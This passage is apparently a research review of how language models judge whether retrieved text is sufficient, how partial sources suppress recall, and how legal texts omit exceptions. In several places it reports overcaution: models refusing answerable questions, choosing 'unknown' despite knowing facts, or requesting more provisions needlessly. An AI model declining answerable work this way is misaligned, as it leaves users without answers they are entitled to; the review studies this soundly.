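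SuffiCE trains a model to predict its success rate before it answers. Some of the test questions needed three paragraphs in sequence. When given only the first two, the model before this training estimated a 0.71 probability that it had enough to answer, but only 6% of its answers were right. After training, its estimate was 0.16. Before training, the model's confidence had risen with each useful paragraph, even though the paragraphs were not enough to answer the question until the last one was added.

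Chen and colleagues reject this approach to sufficiency. In their view, whether passages answer a question depends only on the question and the passages. Training on right and wrong answers teaches a model the limits of its own knowledge, and it rewards a remembered answer as if the passages had supported it. They cite NeoQA, a test about invented news events that no model can remember, on which four methods that judge sufficiency from a generated answer performed barely above chance.

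The right measure depends on the deployment, as does whether the model should use its memory. If the answer has to come from the source, as in Mohammadi's admissions example, a success rate that counts answers from memory is the wrong measure.

### Judging the passages before answering

Chen and colleagues first tested whether models could notice gaps without help. They told 12 open models, with 135 million to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. On 300 insufficient cases, the models answered between 40.0% (Phi-4) and 99.3% (SmolLM2-135M). They also refused up to 29.7% of 300 sufficient cases. More cautious models often refused questions they had enough information to answer. Qwen3-14B, for example, answered only 40.7% of the insufficient cases but refused 27.0% of the sufficient ones.

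This seems to contradict Mohammadi's result that one added sentence nearly eliminated unsupported claims, but the two studies tested different kinds of gaps. Mohammadi designed each question so that its three parts relied on separate knowledge, then left out the material for whole parts. Chen and colleagues' insufficient passages are often on the same topic as the question and lack only one fact. Rayeed and colleagues also found that an explicit instruction to decline did not solve the problem of coarse pages. An instruction may work when a gap is obvious but fail when the text nearly answers the question. The models also differed, and none of the 12 was a leading commercial one.

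The method that Chen and colleagues propose, RINSE, runs before the model answers. They start from three ways in which passages can fall short:

- They leave part of the question unsupported.
- They stay on topic but contain nothing that could serve as an answer.
- They spread the needed facts over several passages, so that none is enough alone and a missing link is easy to overlook.

Suppose a question asks when the director of *Parasite* was born. One passage names the director as Bong Joon-ho, another gives his birth year as 1969, and a third mentions an award that the film won in 2019. The table shows one version of these passages that is sufficient to answer the question and three that are not. For each version, it gives a cue that could let a program identify the label without understanding the text.

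| Version | Question | Passages | Enough? | Possible give-away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | When was the director born? | Director, birth year | Yes (1969) | |
| Deletion | When was the director born? | Director | No | Fewer passages |
| Substitution | When was the director born? | Director, award | No | Patterns in the passages |
| Question swap | Where was the director born? | Director, birth year | No | Wording of the question |

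RINSE has a separate component, called a reader, for each kind of shortfall. The content reader cuts the question into short overlapping pieces and searches the passages for the best match to each piece. It judges matches by shared words, giving rare words more weight, and by relevance scores from a small model. In the deletion version, it should find no good match for the piece about being born.

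The span reader looks for a stretch of text that could be the answer. For each passage, it subtracts the "no answer" score from the best candidate's score, then keeps the highest result across passages. In the question swap, the words "director" and "born" still match, but no passage contains a place. The substitution version is harder for this reader because it contains a year, 2019, which is the right type of answer but answers a different question.

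The latent reader handles facts spread across passages. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, processes the question and the five most relevant passages together without generating text. Chen and colleagues then measure how far the numbers representing its state at one layer point in the direction that separated sufficient from insufficient cases in the training data. In the *Parasite* example, the passage with the birth year does not mention the film, so the model can connect them only by reading the passages together.

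The three scores have different scales and tend to rise with the number of passages, so RINSE adjusts each one before adding them:

sufficiency score = sum over the three readers of (h − c − μ) ÷ σ

Here, h is a reader's raw score, c is the part expected from the number of passages alone, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the corrected scores in the training data. All three readers have equal weight. The best single reader differs between datasets, and a working system cannot determine in advance what sort of gap it will face.

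### Cues that give the label away

A method can do well on such tests without judging sufficiency. On IIRC, a set of questions about incomplete articles, just counting the passages scored 0.891. The score is the share of pairs in which a method rates the sufficient case above the insufficient one, so guessing gives 0.5.

Word overlap was another strong cue. When Chen and colleagues replaced a needed passage from HotpotQA with a distractor, the typical distractor contained 4.6% of the question's words, weighted by rarity, while the passage it replaced contained 44.8%. A program that looked only for the passage with the least overlap scored 0.941. In SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension set, overlap separated answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.993. The score fell to 0.573 when people had written the unanswerable questions to fit the passage.

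Two controls reduce the problem. Chen and colleagues added the same 20 passages to both sides of each HotpotQA pair, which lowered the overlap cue from 0.941 to 0.510. A classifier given the passages but not the question still scored 0.743, so other cues remained. They also compared methods only on pairs whose two sides matched on a given cue. RINSE's score on IIRC fell from 0.926 to 0.773 when both sides had the same number of passages.

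Training data can contain the same shortcuts. Qiu and colleagues' fact-checking model had learned to recognise empty placeholders. They trained another model on unrelated passages, and it recognised 21.6% of the cases in which the evidence was related but insufficient. A model trained on such near misses recognised 69.1%. However, some passages chosen as near misses turn out to contain the answer. When annotators checked 250 candidates, 10.8% were not valid examples of insufficient evidence.

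### How well RINSE works

RINSE averaged 0.837 across six datasets, compared with 0.746 for Self-RAG, the best of ten earlier methods, and 0.784 for the frontier model GPT-6 Luna with the sufficiency prompt from Joren and colleagues. Removing any one of the three readers lowered RINSE's average. RINSE took a median of 36.5 milliseconds per question on one graphics processor.

The comparison with GPT-6 Luna is less one-sided than the averages suggest. GPT-6 Luna answered only yes or no, and it gave both sides the same answer on 26–57% of the pairs in each dataset. Each of these ties counted as half a success. If it tied on 40% of pairs overall, a score of 0.784 would mean it was right on about 97% of the others. It also beat RINSE on SQuAD 2.0 (0.799 against 0.684), where the unanswerable questions closely fit the passages. On IIRC, GPT-6 Luna's disadvantage disappeared when the number of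 passages was equal. RINSE kept a small lead, 0.813 to 0.800, on passages returned by real search methods.

Ranking two sets of passages is also easier than deciding whether one is sufficient. When Chen and colleagues used RINSE to block questions before they reached the 12 models, the average rate of answering insufficient cases fell from 63.6% to 51.1%, but the rate of answering sufficient ones also fell, from 86.1% to 78.3%. A lightweight check of this kind removes some bad answers, but most still get through.

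### A missing exception can pass as sufficient

A better rater would not solve every problem, because some incomplete sources, such as the library leaflet, meet the definition of sufficient context. If someone asks whether they can renew a book online, the leaflet gives a plausible and definitive answer, "yes". The context is therefore sufficient, even though the leaflet omits the exception for reserved books. This follows from the definition, regardless of how any model behaves. Experiments are needed to measure how often models supply such exceptions from memory.

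A defender of the definition could reply that the text is insufficient because it omits the exception, which is necessary information. But a rater can only know this if it already knows about reservations, so its judgment would depend on its memory as well as on the question and the text. And if the mere possibility of an unknown exception made a text insufficient, hardly any text stating a general rule would be sufficient.

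A stricter test is whether the missing information could change the conclusion. *When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi et al., 2026) applies this test to medical scoring systems. One of them, CHADS₂, estimates stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of at least 75, and two points for an earlier stroke or brief stroke-like attack. A total of two or more means high risk. An 80-year-old with heart failure already has two points, so no other information can change the result. A patient with high blood pressure but no heart failure or diabetes, whose age and stroke history are unknown, could score anywhere from one to four.

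Even when given the rules, models partly judge whether a case can be decided by how much relevant information they have. Watanabe and colleagues showed models two incomplete cases and asked which one allowed a decision. At its highest reasoning setting, Claude Opus 4.5 chose wrongly 12.5% of the time. Its error rate rose to 23.3% when the undecidable case included one more relevant fact that still left it undecidable. GPT-5.5's error rate, also at its highest setting, rose from 1.7% to 5.0%.

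This test works because CHADS₂ lists everything that could matter. The library leaflet has no such list, so a reader cannot check whether any missing item would change the answer.

The definition therefore catches a missing answer, an uncovered part of a question and a missing step, because the question shows what is missing. An outdated timetable or a partial list can still count as sufficient, as the leaflet does, because it gives a definite answer. To detect those gaps, a system needs information about the source itself, such as its date, whether it claims to list every condition, or a notice that the search tool cut the results short.

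## Does a partial source stop a model from using what it knows?

A model that reads a page about the Eiffel Tower with no opening date can still answer "1889", but only from memory. Models often answer correctly when the text is insufficient, which shows that they can use their memory alongside a source. In other experiments, however, a text stopped models from using a fact they knew, even though it didn't contradict that fact. Researchers call this effect suppression.

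### How EchoQA tests a known fact

Cheng and colleagues designed EchoQA so that ignorance could not explain a wrong answer. They first used a multiple-choice question to confirm that a model knew a fact, then gave it a text that complemented the fact, contradicted it or was unrelated to it. Finally, they asked a question that required the fact.

In the complementary example, the model reads that Z-man was born on Earth and has to give the shape of his planet. Z-man is invented, so the model can't have learned about him in training. It must take the planet from the text and the shape from memory, as in the Tallinn example.

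The test questions came from four collections, which cover biology, facts about people and creative works, longer multi-step questions, and common sense. The answer options included "unknown", and a model that chooses it in the complementary case has declined to answer even though it has both facts it needs.

Cheng and colleagues also varied how hard the prompt pushed the model towards its memory:

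- The neutral instruction asked the model to combine the text with its own knowledge, and to choose "unknown" if it could not answer.
- "Trust Yourself" added, in the complementary case, that the text was not sufficient and that the model should use its own knowledge to reach the answer.
- "Speak Out Loud" required the model to write down what it knew about the question first, and assured it that it had the knowledge.

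### One fact from the text and one from memory

The table shows how often six models from 2024 chose "unknown" on the complementary biology questions, rounded to whole percentages. In the last column, the text also contained the fact the model had already shown it knew.

| Model | No text | Partial text, neutral | Partial text, "Trust Yourself" | All facts in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 66% | 46% | 35% | 21% |
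| GPT-4o | 36% | 60% | 27% | 8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46% | 76% | 68% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 24% | 63% | 24% | under 1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 18% | 59% | 34% | 13% |
| Qwen 2-7B | 40% | 81% | 74% | 29% |

GPT-4o chose "unknown" for 36.45% of the questions without any text and for 59.90% with partial text, even though the text brought it closer to the answer. With a prompt stating that the text was insufficient, the rate fell to 26.94%. The other models also chose "unknown" more often with partial text than without any, except o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before answering. Its rate fell from 65.78% without text to 46.12% with partial text.

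The rise from the first column to the second is weaker evidence of suppression than it looks. The biology questions are about invented organisms whose names resemble real ones, so a model without text can guess. One question asked what is eaten by the animal that shares a roost with "Myotis lucifralis". Without text, Llama 3.1-70B treated the name as *Myotis lucifugus*, the little brown bat, and picked a family of moths, the only insects among the options. The answer was correct, but the model had not worked out which animal shared the roost.

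The text then identified that animal as *Myotis nattereri*, another bat. Llama's reasoning included the correct answer, moths, as a possible guess, but Llama chose "unknown" because the text did not list this bat's prey. Cheng and colleagues read 200 cases in which Llama had succeeded without text and failed with it. In 93.5% of them, the model relied on the text and the answer options, and even described the information as insufficient.

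A better comparison is between partial text and text with all the facts, because the prompt was the same and the model had to combine the same facts. Adding the missing fact, which GPT-4o already knew, lowered its "unknown" rate by about 52 percentage points, from 59.90% to 8.08%. The same change lowered o1-preview's rate by about 25 points. So o1-preview also often failed to supply a fact it had passed a test on, even though partial text made it more willing to answer.

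Some of this difference may still be due to the test of what each model knew, because it included yes-or-no questions that a model could pass by guessing. Models also used their memory more readily in subjects other than biology, and their accuracy on commonsense questions was nearly double that on biology questions.

The "Trust Yourself" results show that the model could supply much of the missing knowledge, but the instruction isn't a practical remedy. It tells the model that the text is insufficient, and a working system would first have to find that out. Cheng and colleagues make the same point.

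### Text that leaves the answer out

The irrelevant case avoids the problem of guessing from invented names. In one example, the question is who wrote the novel *The Program*, and the passages describe two other authors, Anna Todd and Cormac McCarthy. The models had already shown that they knew the answers to such questions. Under the neutral instruction, GPT-4o still chose "unknown" in 50.38% of cases and Qwen 2-7B in 80.59%, compared with 6.12% for o1-preview.

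"Trust Yourself" reduced GPT-4o's rate to 13.46%, and "Speak Out Loud" reduced it to 0.53%. Accuracy rose to about 80% for most models, so they weren't just guessing more often. This fits the evidence from attention heads that a memorized answer can remain available even when the model doesn't give it.

In a variant closer to the Eiffel Tower page, Cheng and colleagues deleted a property that the model knew from an organism's profile, then asked about that property. With the neutral instruction, models answered from memory in up to 60% of these cases. When the profile instead contained a false property, they did so in mostly under 10% of cases. Omitting a property therefore interfered less with models' use of memory than stating a false one, but models still often failed to supply the missing property.

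Jeripity Venkata treats suppression of a model's own knowledge as a baseline that applies whenever the model reads any text, and cites EchoQA for a rate of over 60% regardless of the text's relevance. But Cheng and colleagues report that figure for scientific knowledge, and o1-preview's rate of 6.12% shows that it doesn't hold for every model and subject. Jeripity Venkata's own tests of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used false sentences, so they don't show whether complementary or irrelevant text also suppresses knowledge in these newer models.

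The closest parallel from 2026 comes from Rayeed and colleagues, who tested small open models on pages about drugs. A page that mentioned neither the disease in question nor its family made the models decline to answer 28.5 percentage points more often than they did with no page. But the researchers did not limit the test to facts the models knew. In a closed-book test, Qwen2.5-7B was right on only 32.0% of facts of the kind tested, so many of the answers the models withheld would probably have been wrong.

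This result also helps explain why retrieved text made models abstain less in the comparison by Joren and colleagues but more in EchoQA. Pages that named the disease's family raised abstention by only about 15 points over no page, half as much as pages that mentioned neither the disease nor its family. A model seems more likely to answer when the text contains something that resembles an answer than when it contains nothing like one.

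### Correct answers lost after a search

In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026) measured suppression in a system that searches repeatedly. They gave eleven models 1,186 chemistry questions that took one to four steps to answer. Each model answered first from memory, then with a search system. The system returned ten passages for the original question, and the model could then search again or finish, with a limit of five searches.

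Their Parametric Suppression Rate is the share of correct closed-book answers that become wrong after the search:

suppression rate = questions right without text but wrong after the search ÷ all questions right without text

The average rate was 6.7%. Mistral Large had the highest at 14.1%, followed by Llama 3.3 70B at 11.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 3.4%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest at 2.7%.

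Even for Mistral Large, the losses were small compared with the gains. It answered 383 questions correctly from memory and got about 54 of them (14.1%) wrong when it searched. But searching also let it answer about 564 questions it had previously got wrong, so its overall accuracy rose from 32.29% to 75.30%.

Astaraki and colleagues suggest three causes, though they didn't test them separately. Training to follow instructions may teach a model to favour text in the prompt over its own knowledge. Conflicting or fragmentary passages may make the model less certain of a correct answer. An irrelevant result early in a chain of searches may misdirect its later reasoning.

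The system's design is another possible explanation. At the finishing step, the system instructed the model to answer strictly from the passages it had found. Following that instruction would rule out a correct answer from memory if the passages didn't support it. The rate also includes closed-book answers that were lucky guesses, which a model might not have repeated even without a search.

The rate can also miss suppression. If the passages contain the answer, a model can be right without using its memory. A low rate therefore shows that searching did little harm to answers the model already had, but not that the model combined its memory and the passages well.

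In the same study, Astaraki and colleagues also looked at questions that each model could not answer from memory, and checked whether its searches had found something on every required step. Accuracy averaged 77.9% when they had and 49.2% when they had missed at least one step. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the lowest suppression rate, lost the most accuracy when a step was missing, 41.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 14.7 points and GPT-5 lost 15.8.

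Astaraki and colleagues think the models less affected by missing steps probably filled them in using strong parametric knowledge. If so, these models were doing what the Tallinn question requires. But questions with missing steps may also have been harder in other ways, and a model could sometimes skip a step if a passage named the final answer.

### Examples that displace a scientific law

Text can also change how a model solves a problem even when it leaves nothing out and contradicts nothing. *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies the effect of including solved examples in a prompt. In one task, the model is given temperature readings from a cooling object and has to predict when the object will reach a certain temperature. It can recall Newton's law of cooling, work out the cooling rate and the surrounding temperature,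 and calculate the time.

GPT-5.2 received 60 such tasks from five fields, each with 50 sets of numbers. In one condition, the prompt also contained ten examples with their correct results but no working. The examples followed the same law as the task, so they agreed with what the model knew. GPT-4o then classified each solution as based on the law, on patterns in the examples, or on both. Its labels matched human annotators' labels on 96% of a sample of 100 solutions.

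| Field | Law-based solutions, no examples | Law-based solutions, ten examples | Accuracy, no examples | Accuracy, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 100.0% | 80.3% | 88.3% | 72.7% |
| Chemistry | 91.8% | 81.3% | 66.0% | 59.8% |
| Physics | 99.8% | 93.8% | 85.0% | 85.2% |
| Biology | 87.8% | 74.7% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Geoscience | 85.7% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 68.7% |

The model used the law less often in every field, but accuracy fell clearly only in economics and chemistry. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 73.2% to 71.8%, so that measure alone would not have shown these changes.

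An economics task shows how the examples did harm. It asked for the consumer surplus in a market with two competing firms, which is how much more buyers would have been willing to pay than they did. Without examples, GPT-5.2 derived the correct value of 1,481.5. With examples, it still calculated the quantity sold from the law, but then estimated the surplus by drawing a straight line between the two nearest examples, which gave 1,544.8.

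In geoscience, the examples supplied information that the model lacked. In a task about sediment sinking through water, GPT-5.2 knew the law but subtracted a change in depth that it should have added, and the examples showed the right direction. Jang and colleagues argue that the higher accuracy in this field hides a loss of scientific reasoning, and report that 32% of the correct answers with examples lacked a correct derivation. However, accuracy also rose from 54.1% to 71.6% among solutions that still used the law, so the examples may have clarified the tasks as well as drawn the model away from the law.

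Jang and colleagues tested what triggers recall of a law by replacing the scientific terms in the problems with made-up ones and leaving the mathematics unchanged. Without examples, accuracy fell from 55–88%, depending on the field, to 2.5–14%. The model evidently used the problem's vocabulary to recognise which law to use. With examples, accuracy on the reworded problems was 22–40%, since the model could still look for patterns in the numbers.

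In Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3, examples also lowered accuracy in economics and raised it in geoscience. Naming the formula in the prompt, or making the model state it before seeing the examples, did not reliably prevent the shift across fields.

These examples give the model another method, while the incomplete page about the Eiffel Tower gives it no other way to find the opening date. The study still shows that text can reduce a model's use of its knowledge when the two agree, including in models newer than those in EchoQA. But the reduction was only partial, because most solutions in every field still used the law.

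### A smaller loss with knowledge graphs

Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, found much less suppression. Canedo tested six models on 125 questions about knowledge graph facts, which have three parts, such as "Sungkyunkwan University, country, South Korea". Canedo scored the answers by F1, which measures from 0 to 1 how well an answer's words match the reference answer.

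With the right facts in the prompt, the models averaged 0.627. When Canedo replaced these with facts from an unrelated question, the score fell to 0.231. Suppression doesn't explain the whole drop, because the models had also lost the information they needed. When they had no facts and relied on memory alone, they scored 0.299, so adding unrelated facts lowered the score by only 0.068.

The results varied widely between models, which the average doesn't show. When given unrelated facts instead of none, GPT-5's score rose from 0.334 to 0.387 and GPT-5 Mini's from 0.282 to 0.356. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost almost all of their score, with Haiku scoring 0.027.

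Even the figure of 0.068 doesn't isolate the effect of adding unrelated facts, because the prompts' instructions also differed. The prompt without facts asked the model to answer to the best of its knowledge, while the one with unrelated facts asked it to use them along with its own knowledge. Canedo therefore treats the result as a sign that suppression was small, not as a measure of its exact size.

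Unrelated facts also differ from a partial source. Some of the graphs Canedo built for the right question were partial, particularly for four-step questions, where only 4 of 11 checked graphs contained every correct answer. On these questions, models that could use their own knowledge scored 0.545 without a graph and 0.425 with one. This loss of 0.120 is larger than the average loss from unrelated facts, but it is based on 12 questions, and the two scores again came from different prompts.

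### Why the results differ

Much of the contrast comes from which questions the studies count. EchoQA includes only facts that a model has shown it knows, so every failure could be a loss of knowledge. Canedo's average includes many questions that the models couldn't answer anyway. They scored only 0.299 from memory, so a drop of 0.068 is a loss of about 23%. On questions that the models could answer unaided, they scored 0.551 when given unrelated facts, so the loss on that group may have been considerable.

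Instructions can also make a model appear to lose knowledge. When Canedo told models to use only the provided facts and then provided none, their score fell from 0.299 to 0.035. The models were following the instruction, so we can't infer much from the drop about whether text interferes with memory. In an earlier version of the study, Canedo compared models given a graph and this strict instruction with models given no graph and a freer instruction, and concluded that graphs harmed answers to questions with three or four steps. The harm disappeared when both conditions used the strict prompt, and Canedo retracted the conclusion.

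A smaller effect appears in *Evolve* (2026), which gives a small language model stored notes to consult. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and academic knowledge, the model scored 65.2% when instructed to defer to the notes and 68.4–68.8% when it could fall back on its own knowledge.

But instructions don't fully explain EchoQA's results. Its neutral prompt explicitly asked models to use their own knowledge, yet GPT-4o still chose "unknown" for half of the questions paired with irrelevant text. GPT-5's performance didn't drop under Canedo's freer prompt, which made nearly the same request.

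The option to choose "unknown" probably contributes to the difference. EchoQA's prompt lets a model choose it instead of answering from weak memory. The option may also mean different things with and without a text. Rayeed and colleagues worded theirs as "Not enough information to tell", which could reasonably be read as referring to the supplied text. Canedo's questions had no such list of options, so they gave a model less reason to decline.

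Stronger models also appear to keep more of their knowledge when the text is irrelevant. With irrelevant text, o1-preview far outperformed the other models in EchoQA, and GPT-5 showed no loss in Canedo's test. But a newer model isn't necessarily safer, since Haiku 4.5 is newer than GPT-4o and lost nearly everything. Strong models can also still suppress some knowledge. GPT-5.2 used scientific laws less often when it saw examples.

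None of these studies repeats EchoQA's complementary test on a model newer than o1-preview. A repeat would need to use the same prompt with and without the text, and count correct answers as well as "unknown" ones. Otherwise, a model that has become more cautious would look the same as one that has failed to use what it knows.

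## What happens when a source states a rule and omits the exception?

Legal sources often omit exceptions, as the library leaflet does for reserved books. A statute often states a general rule whose limits appear in another statute, a constitution or a court decision. A system can therefore quote the statute word for word and still mislead. De Martim (2026) argues in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* that search tools select text that resembles the question, which doesn't show whether a court has since limited or struck down a provision. Binding decisions can also change what a provision means in practice without changing its wording.

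Like the leaflet, a statute that states the rule without the exception can pass a sufficiency test because it gives a definite answer. The reader then depends on the model to supply the exception from its training.

### A statute without the case that limits it

Kannan Murugapandian (2026), in *Reasoning Over Recall*, tested whether models do so. The questions came from *LegalBench* (2023), a large collection of legal reasoning tasks with reference answers. Kannan used 239 of them:

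- 94 on hearsay, which is roughly an out-of-court statement that someone offers in court to prove that what it asserts is true
- 95 on trademarks, which the models had to sort into five categories by how distinctive they are
- 50 on personal jurisdiction, which is whether a court has authority over a particular defendant

GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered every question in three judicial roles, with and without retrieved text. The search system could return the relevant statute or rule, but Kannan programmed it to withhold a controlling authority for each task, such as a Supreme Court decision. Kannan's *Technical Setup of "Reasoning Over Recall"* reports 4,302 trials (239 questions × 3 models × 3 roles × 2 conditions).

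The models' combined accuracy fell from 87% without text to 78% with it. Murugapandian's *Judgement Day* (2026), the slides of a conference talk, gives the results by model and task. DeepSeek R1 fell from 85% to 76%, GPT-5 from 86% to 78%, and Gemini from 81% to 75%. Accuracy fell 21 points on hearsay, from 77% to 56%, but only 2 points on personal jurisdiction, and it did not change on trademarks. Weighted by the number of questions in each task, hearsay accounts for about 95% of the overall drop.

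Kannan calls the effect "statutory myopia" and explains it with a conflict between two legal authorities. Courts normally exclude hearsay, but Federal Rule of Evidence 803 lists exceptions. One covers excited utterances, statements people make about a startling event while still under the stress of it. In *Crawford v. Washington*, the US Supreme Court limited the use of such exceptions in criminal trials. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Confrontation Clause Reshaped* (2004), prosecutors can use an absent witness's "testimonial" statement only if the witness is unavailable and the accused had an earlier opportunity to cross-examine them. The court's own summary, which the West Virginia Judiciary (2024) reproduces, counts police interrogations as testimonial.

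If a shaken victim names the attacker in a police interview and later cannot testify, Rule 803 might let the prosecution use the statement, but *Crawford* might keep it out. Rule 803 doesn't include this limit. In Kannan's account, models given no text recalled *Crawford* and applied it, but models that read Rule 803 applied only its hearsay exception.

The assigned role also affected how many points models lost. They lost up to 12.1 points with the textualist prompt, which read "Interpret strictly by ordinary meaning. Ignore intent or consequences." They lost 5.9 to 7.9 points when prompted to advance the law's purpose, and as little as 3.8 when prompted to put real-world impact and fairness above rigid rules. The direction makes sense, since the textualist prompt more or less instructs a model to stick to the text. But the 12.1 comes from DeepSeek R1 and the 3.8 from Gemini, so the gap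 partly reflects differences between the models.

### *Crawford* does not affect the reference answers

Kannan describes the hearsay task as deciding whether evidence is admissible. According to the task's documentation, Hazy Research's *hearsay*, a model has to decide only whether the evidence is hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court that a party is offering to prove that it is true. The documentation expressly ignores the exceptions that make some hearsay admissible. *FramingQA* (2026), a later benchmark that reuses the task, also ignores them, on the advice of legal experts.

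In the documentation's example, the issue at trial is whether Alex was a soccer fan. Alex's remark to his brother, "I like soccer," is hearsay because it matters only if it is true. If Alex had called Real Madrid the greatest team, the remark would not be hearsay, because nobody is trying to prove that Real Madrid is the greatest.

*Crawford* determines whether a court may admit certain hearsay, not whether a statement is hearsay. None of the 94 reference answers depends on it, so a model did not need it to answer correctly. Withholding it could have affected the scores only if a model treated "inadmissible" as meaning "hearsay" and reached the right label through that mistake.

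The text that the models did receive is a more likely explanation. According to the slides, it came from Rules 801 to 803, which contain many exceptions that the reference answers ignore. As the University of Iowa's *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)* shows, Rule 803 allows statements about the speaker's state of mind at the time, which arguably covers "I like soccer." The remark is still hearsay, but a model that has just read the exception may answer that it is not.

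Rule 801 creates a bigger problem because it excludes some statements from the definition of hearsay, including a party's own statement when the opposing side offers it. If Alex were a party and the other side offered his remark, the remark would be hearsay under the benchmark's simplified definition but not under the actual rule. A model whose source included this exception would get the question wrong by applying it correctly.

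Other work on the same task makes this explanation more plausible. To correct models' errors, *Trace2Policy* (2026) added an instruction that statements under the state-of-mind exceptions are still hearsay. Models' answers also depend on how the instructions are worded. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), more detailed instructions corrected seven of GPT-4.1 Mini's answers to 49 test questions, but made six others wrong. Extra text about hearsay can therefore change many answers even if it omits nothing important.

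Kannan could have tested the two explanations by supplying the statute and the precedent together, but the count of 4,302 trials implies that this condition was not run. The omission would be a plausible cause if accuracy had recovered once the models could read *Crawford*, whereas the rules themselves would be the more likely cause if it had stayed near 56%.

The slides also list as limitations that Kannan did no formal statistical testing and did not verify the inference that the models knew the case law. In an audit of 25 hearsay failures, Kannan attributed 60% to relevant text that lacked the overriding decision and 40% to text that was not relevant enough. The first group also needs another explanation, because the overriding decision could not change the label.

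Personal jurisdiction tests Kannan's idea better, because the answer there does depend on case law, in this case the courts' "minimum contacts" standard. Accuracy fell by only 2 points. Kannan attributes this to the standard being so well known that retrieved text doesn't keep models from recalling it. If so, the models mostly supplied the missing law from memory, as a good answer requires.

The drop on the hearsay task still matters to anyone who builds legal tools, because accurate legal text made three strong models perform worse. But it doesn't show that the models failed to apply an exception. Testing for that would require questions about admissibility whose reference answers change when the exception applies. The paper that introduced the hearsay task leaves such a benchmark to future work.

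### Rules that point to other rules

Some legal texts name the provision that supplies what they omit, so the reader can see the gap. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) introduces SearchFireSafety, a benchmark built from South Korean fire regulations, in which acts set out principles and leave the details to decrees, rules and technical standards. One provision, for example, defines a "windowless floor" as one whose openings total no more than 1/30 of its floor area. To learn how to measure floor area, the reader has to follow a reference to a building decree, which measures from the centrelines of the walls.

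The researchers had GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions from pairs of linked provisions, then removed those answerable from the first provision alone, leaving 3,395. Five models answered these questions with no text, with both provisions, and with only the first. When a model had only the first provision, its answer counted as correct only if it said there was not enough information.

GPT-4o gave that answer 72.1% of the time, and the four other models between 43.0% and 54.4%. When given both provisions, each of the five chose the right answer in 79–86% of cases. The models could usually combine the two provisions, but most of them often answered anyway when one was missing.

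This scoring treats a correct answer from memory as an error. The models had answered 56–67% of the questions correctly without any text, so some of the answers marked wrong were probably correct. The same problem affects another finding. When Chae and colleagues trained two Qwen models further on legal text, the models became more accurate when given no text or both provisions, but declined to answer less often when given only one. Chae and colleagues see this as overconfidence, but a better memory of the missing provision would produce the same pattern.

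Strict scoring makes sense if the user must be able to cite the provision, as in Mohammadi's admissions example, but it doesn't measure how often the answers would have misled anyone.

The references between provisions also help with retrieval. Chae and colleagues tested this on 876 questions that people had sent to the National Fire Agency. Their method runs an ordinary search, then raises the ranking of provisions that the top results cite. The share of needed provisions among the first ten results rose from 48.7% to 53.3% with one search model but only from 53.8% to 54.7% with another, so nearly half were still missing from the first ten in both cases.

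Rule 803 doesn't cite *Crawford*, so a system that followed the rule's references would not find the case. It would need a record of later decisions that limit each rule. Kannan proposes a database that stores these links, so that a search for a statute also returns the cases that govern its use.

### Naming the missing provision

A legal assistant that notices a gap must also identify what is missing. *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) tests this with 279 questions based on 22 consultations from the Korea Legal Aid Corporation. A model is given a legal question and some provisions, then picks one of four options. Three name specific provisions, and one is always that no further provision is needed.

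In the "Partial" condition, the model has only some of the provisions it needs. In the "Insufficient" condition, it has none of them, only provisions that courts cite in similar cases. The table shows how often each model chose correctly.

| Model | All needed provisions | Some (Partial) | None (Insufficient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 88.5% | 71.7% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 97.3% | 65.1% | 75.6% |
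| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 100.0% | 63.6% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low reasoning | 99.3% | 64.8% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.3% | 68.2% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 87.8% | 65.4% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, instruct | 32.7% | 75.7% | 74.8% |

Nearly every model did worse with some of the provisions than with none. Jung and colleagues suggest that a partly relevant text prompts the model to draw on related knowledge and then reach a conclusion too early. This fits Rayeed and colleagues' finding that models declined to answer less often when given pages naming a family of diseases than when given uninformative pages.

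Jung and colleagues also report that more reasoning tends to lower accuracy in the Partial condition. GPT-5's Partial score fell from 71.7% to 65.1% when it reasoned more. But its score with all the provisions rose from 88.5% to 97.3%, so it may simply have become more likely to treat the provisions it had as sufficient. The instruct version of Qwen3 showed the opposite tendency. It had the best Partial score but recognised a complete set of provisions only 32.7% of the time, so it evidently requested more law whether or not it needed any. A Partial score therefore means little without the score for complete text.

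One variation suggests that memory caused some of the errors. When the researchers put unrelated Chinese legal questions and answers before the prompt, GPT-5's Partial score at low reasoning rose by up to 4.4 points, while random characters had almost no effect. Jung and colleagues think the unrelated legal text made the model rely less on its own knowledge. If they are right, this helped because the task was to judge the supplied provisions.

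### The right law for the wrong date

A statute can also mislead because it is the wrong version. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) presents 312 questions about German law whose answers depend on the date of the events. Gemini 3 Pro drafted 697 questions, and legal reviewers kept the 312 that were sound.

In some of the questions, the model's knowledge is out of date. In one, a tenant emails an objection to an eviction in February 2025. German law required a signed letter until the end of 2024, but an email has been enough since then. A model that learned the earlier rule will wrongly reject the objection.

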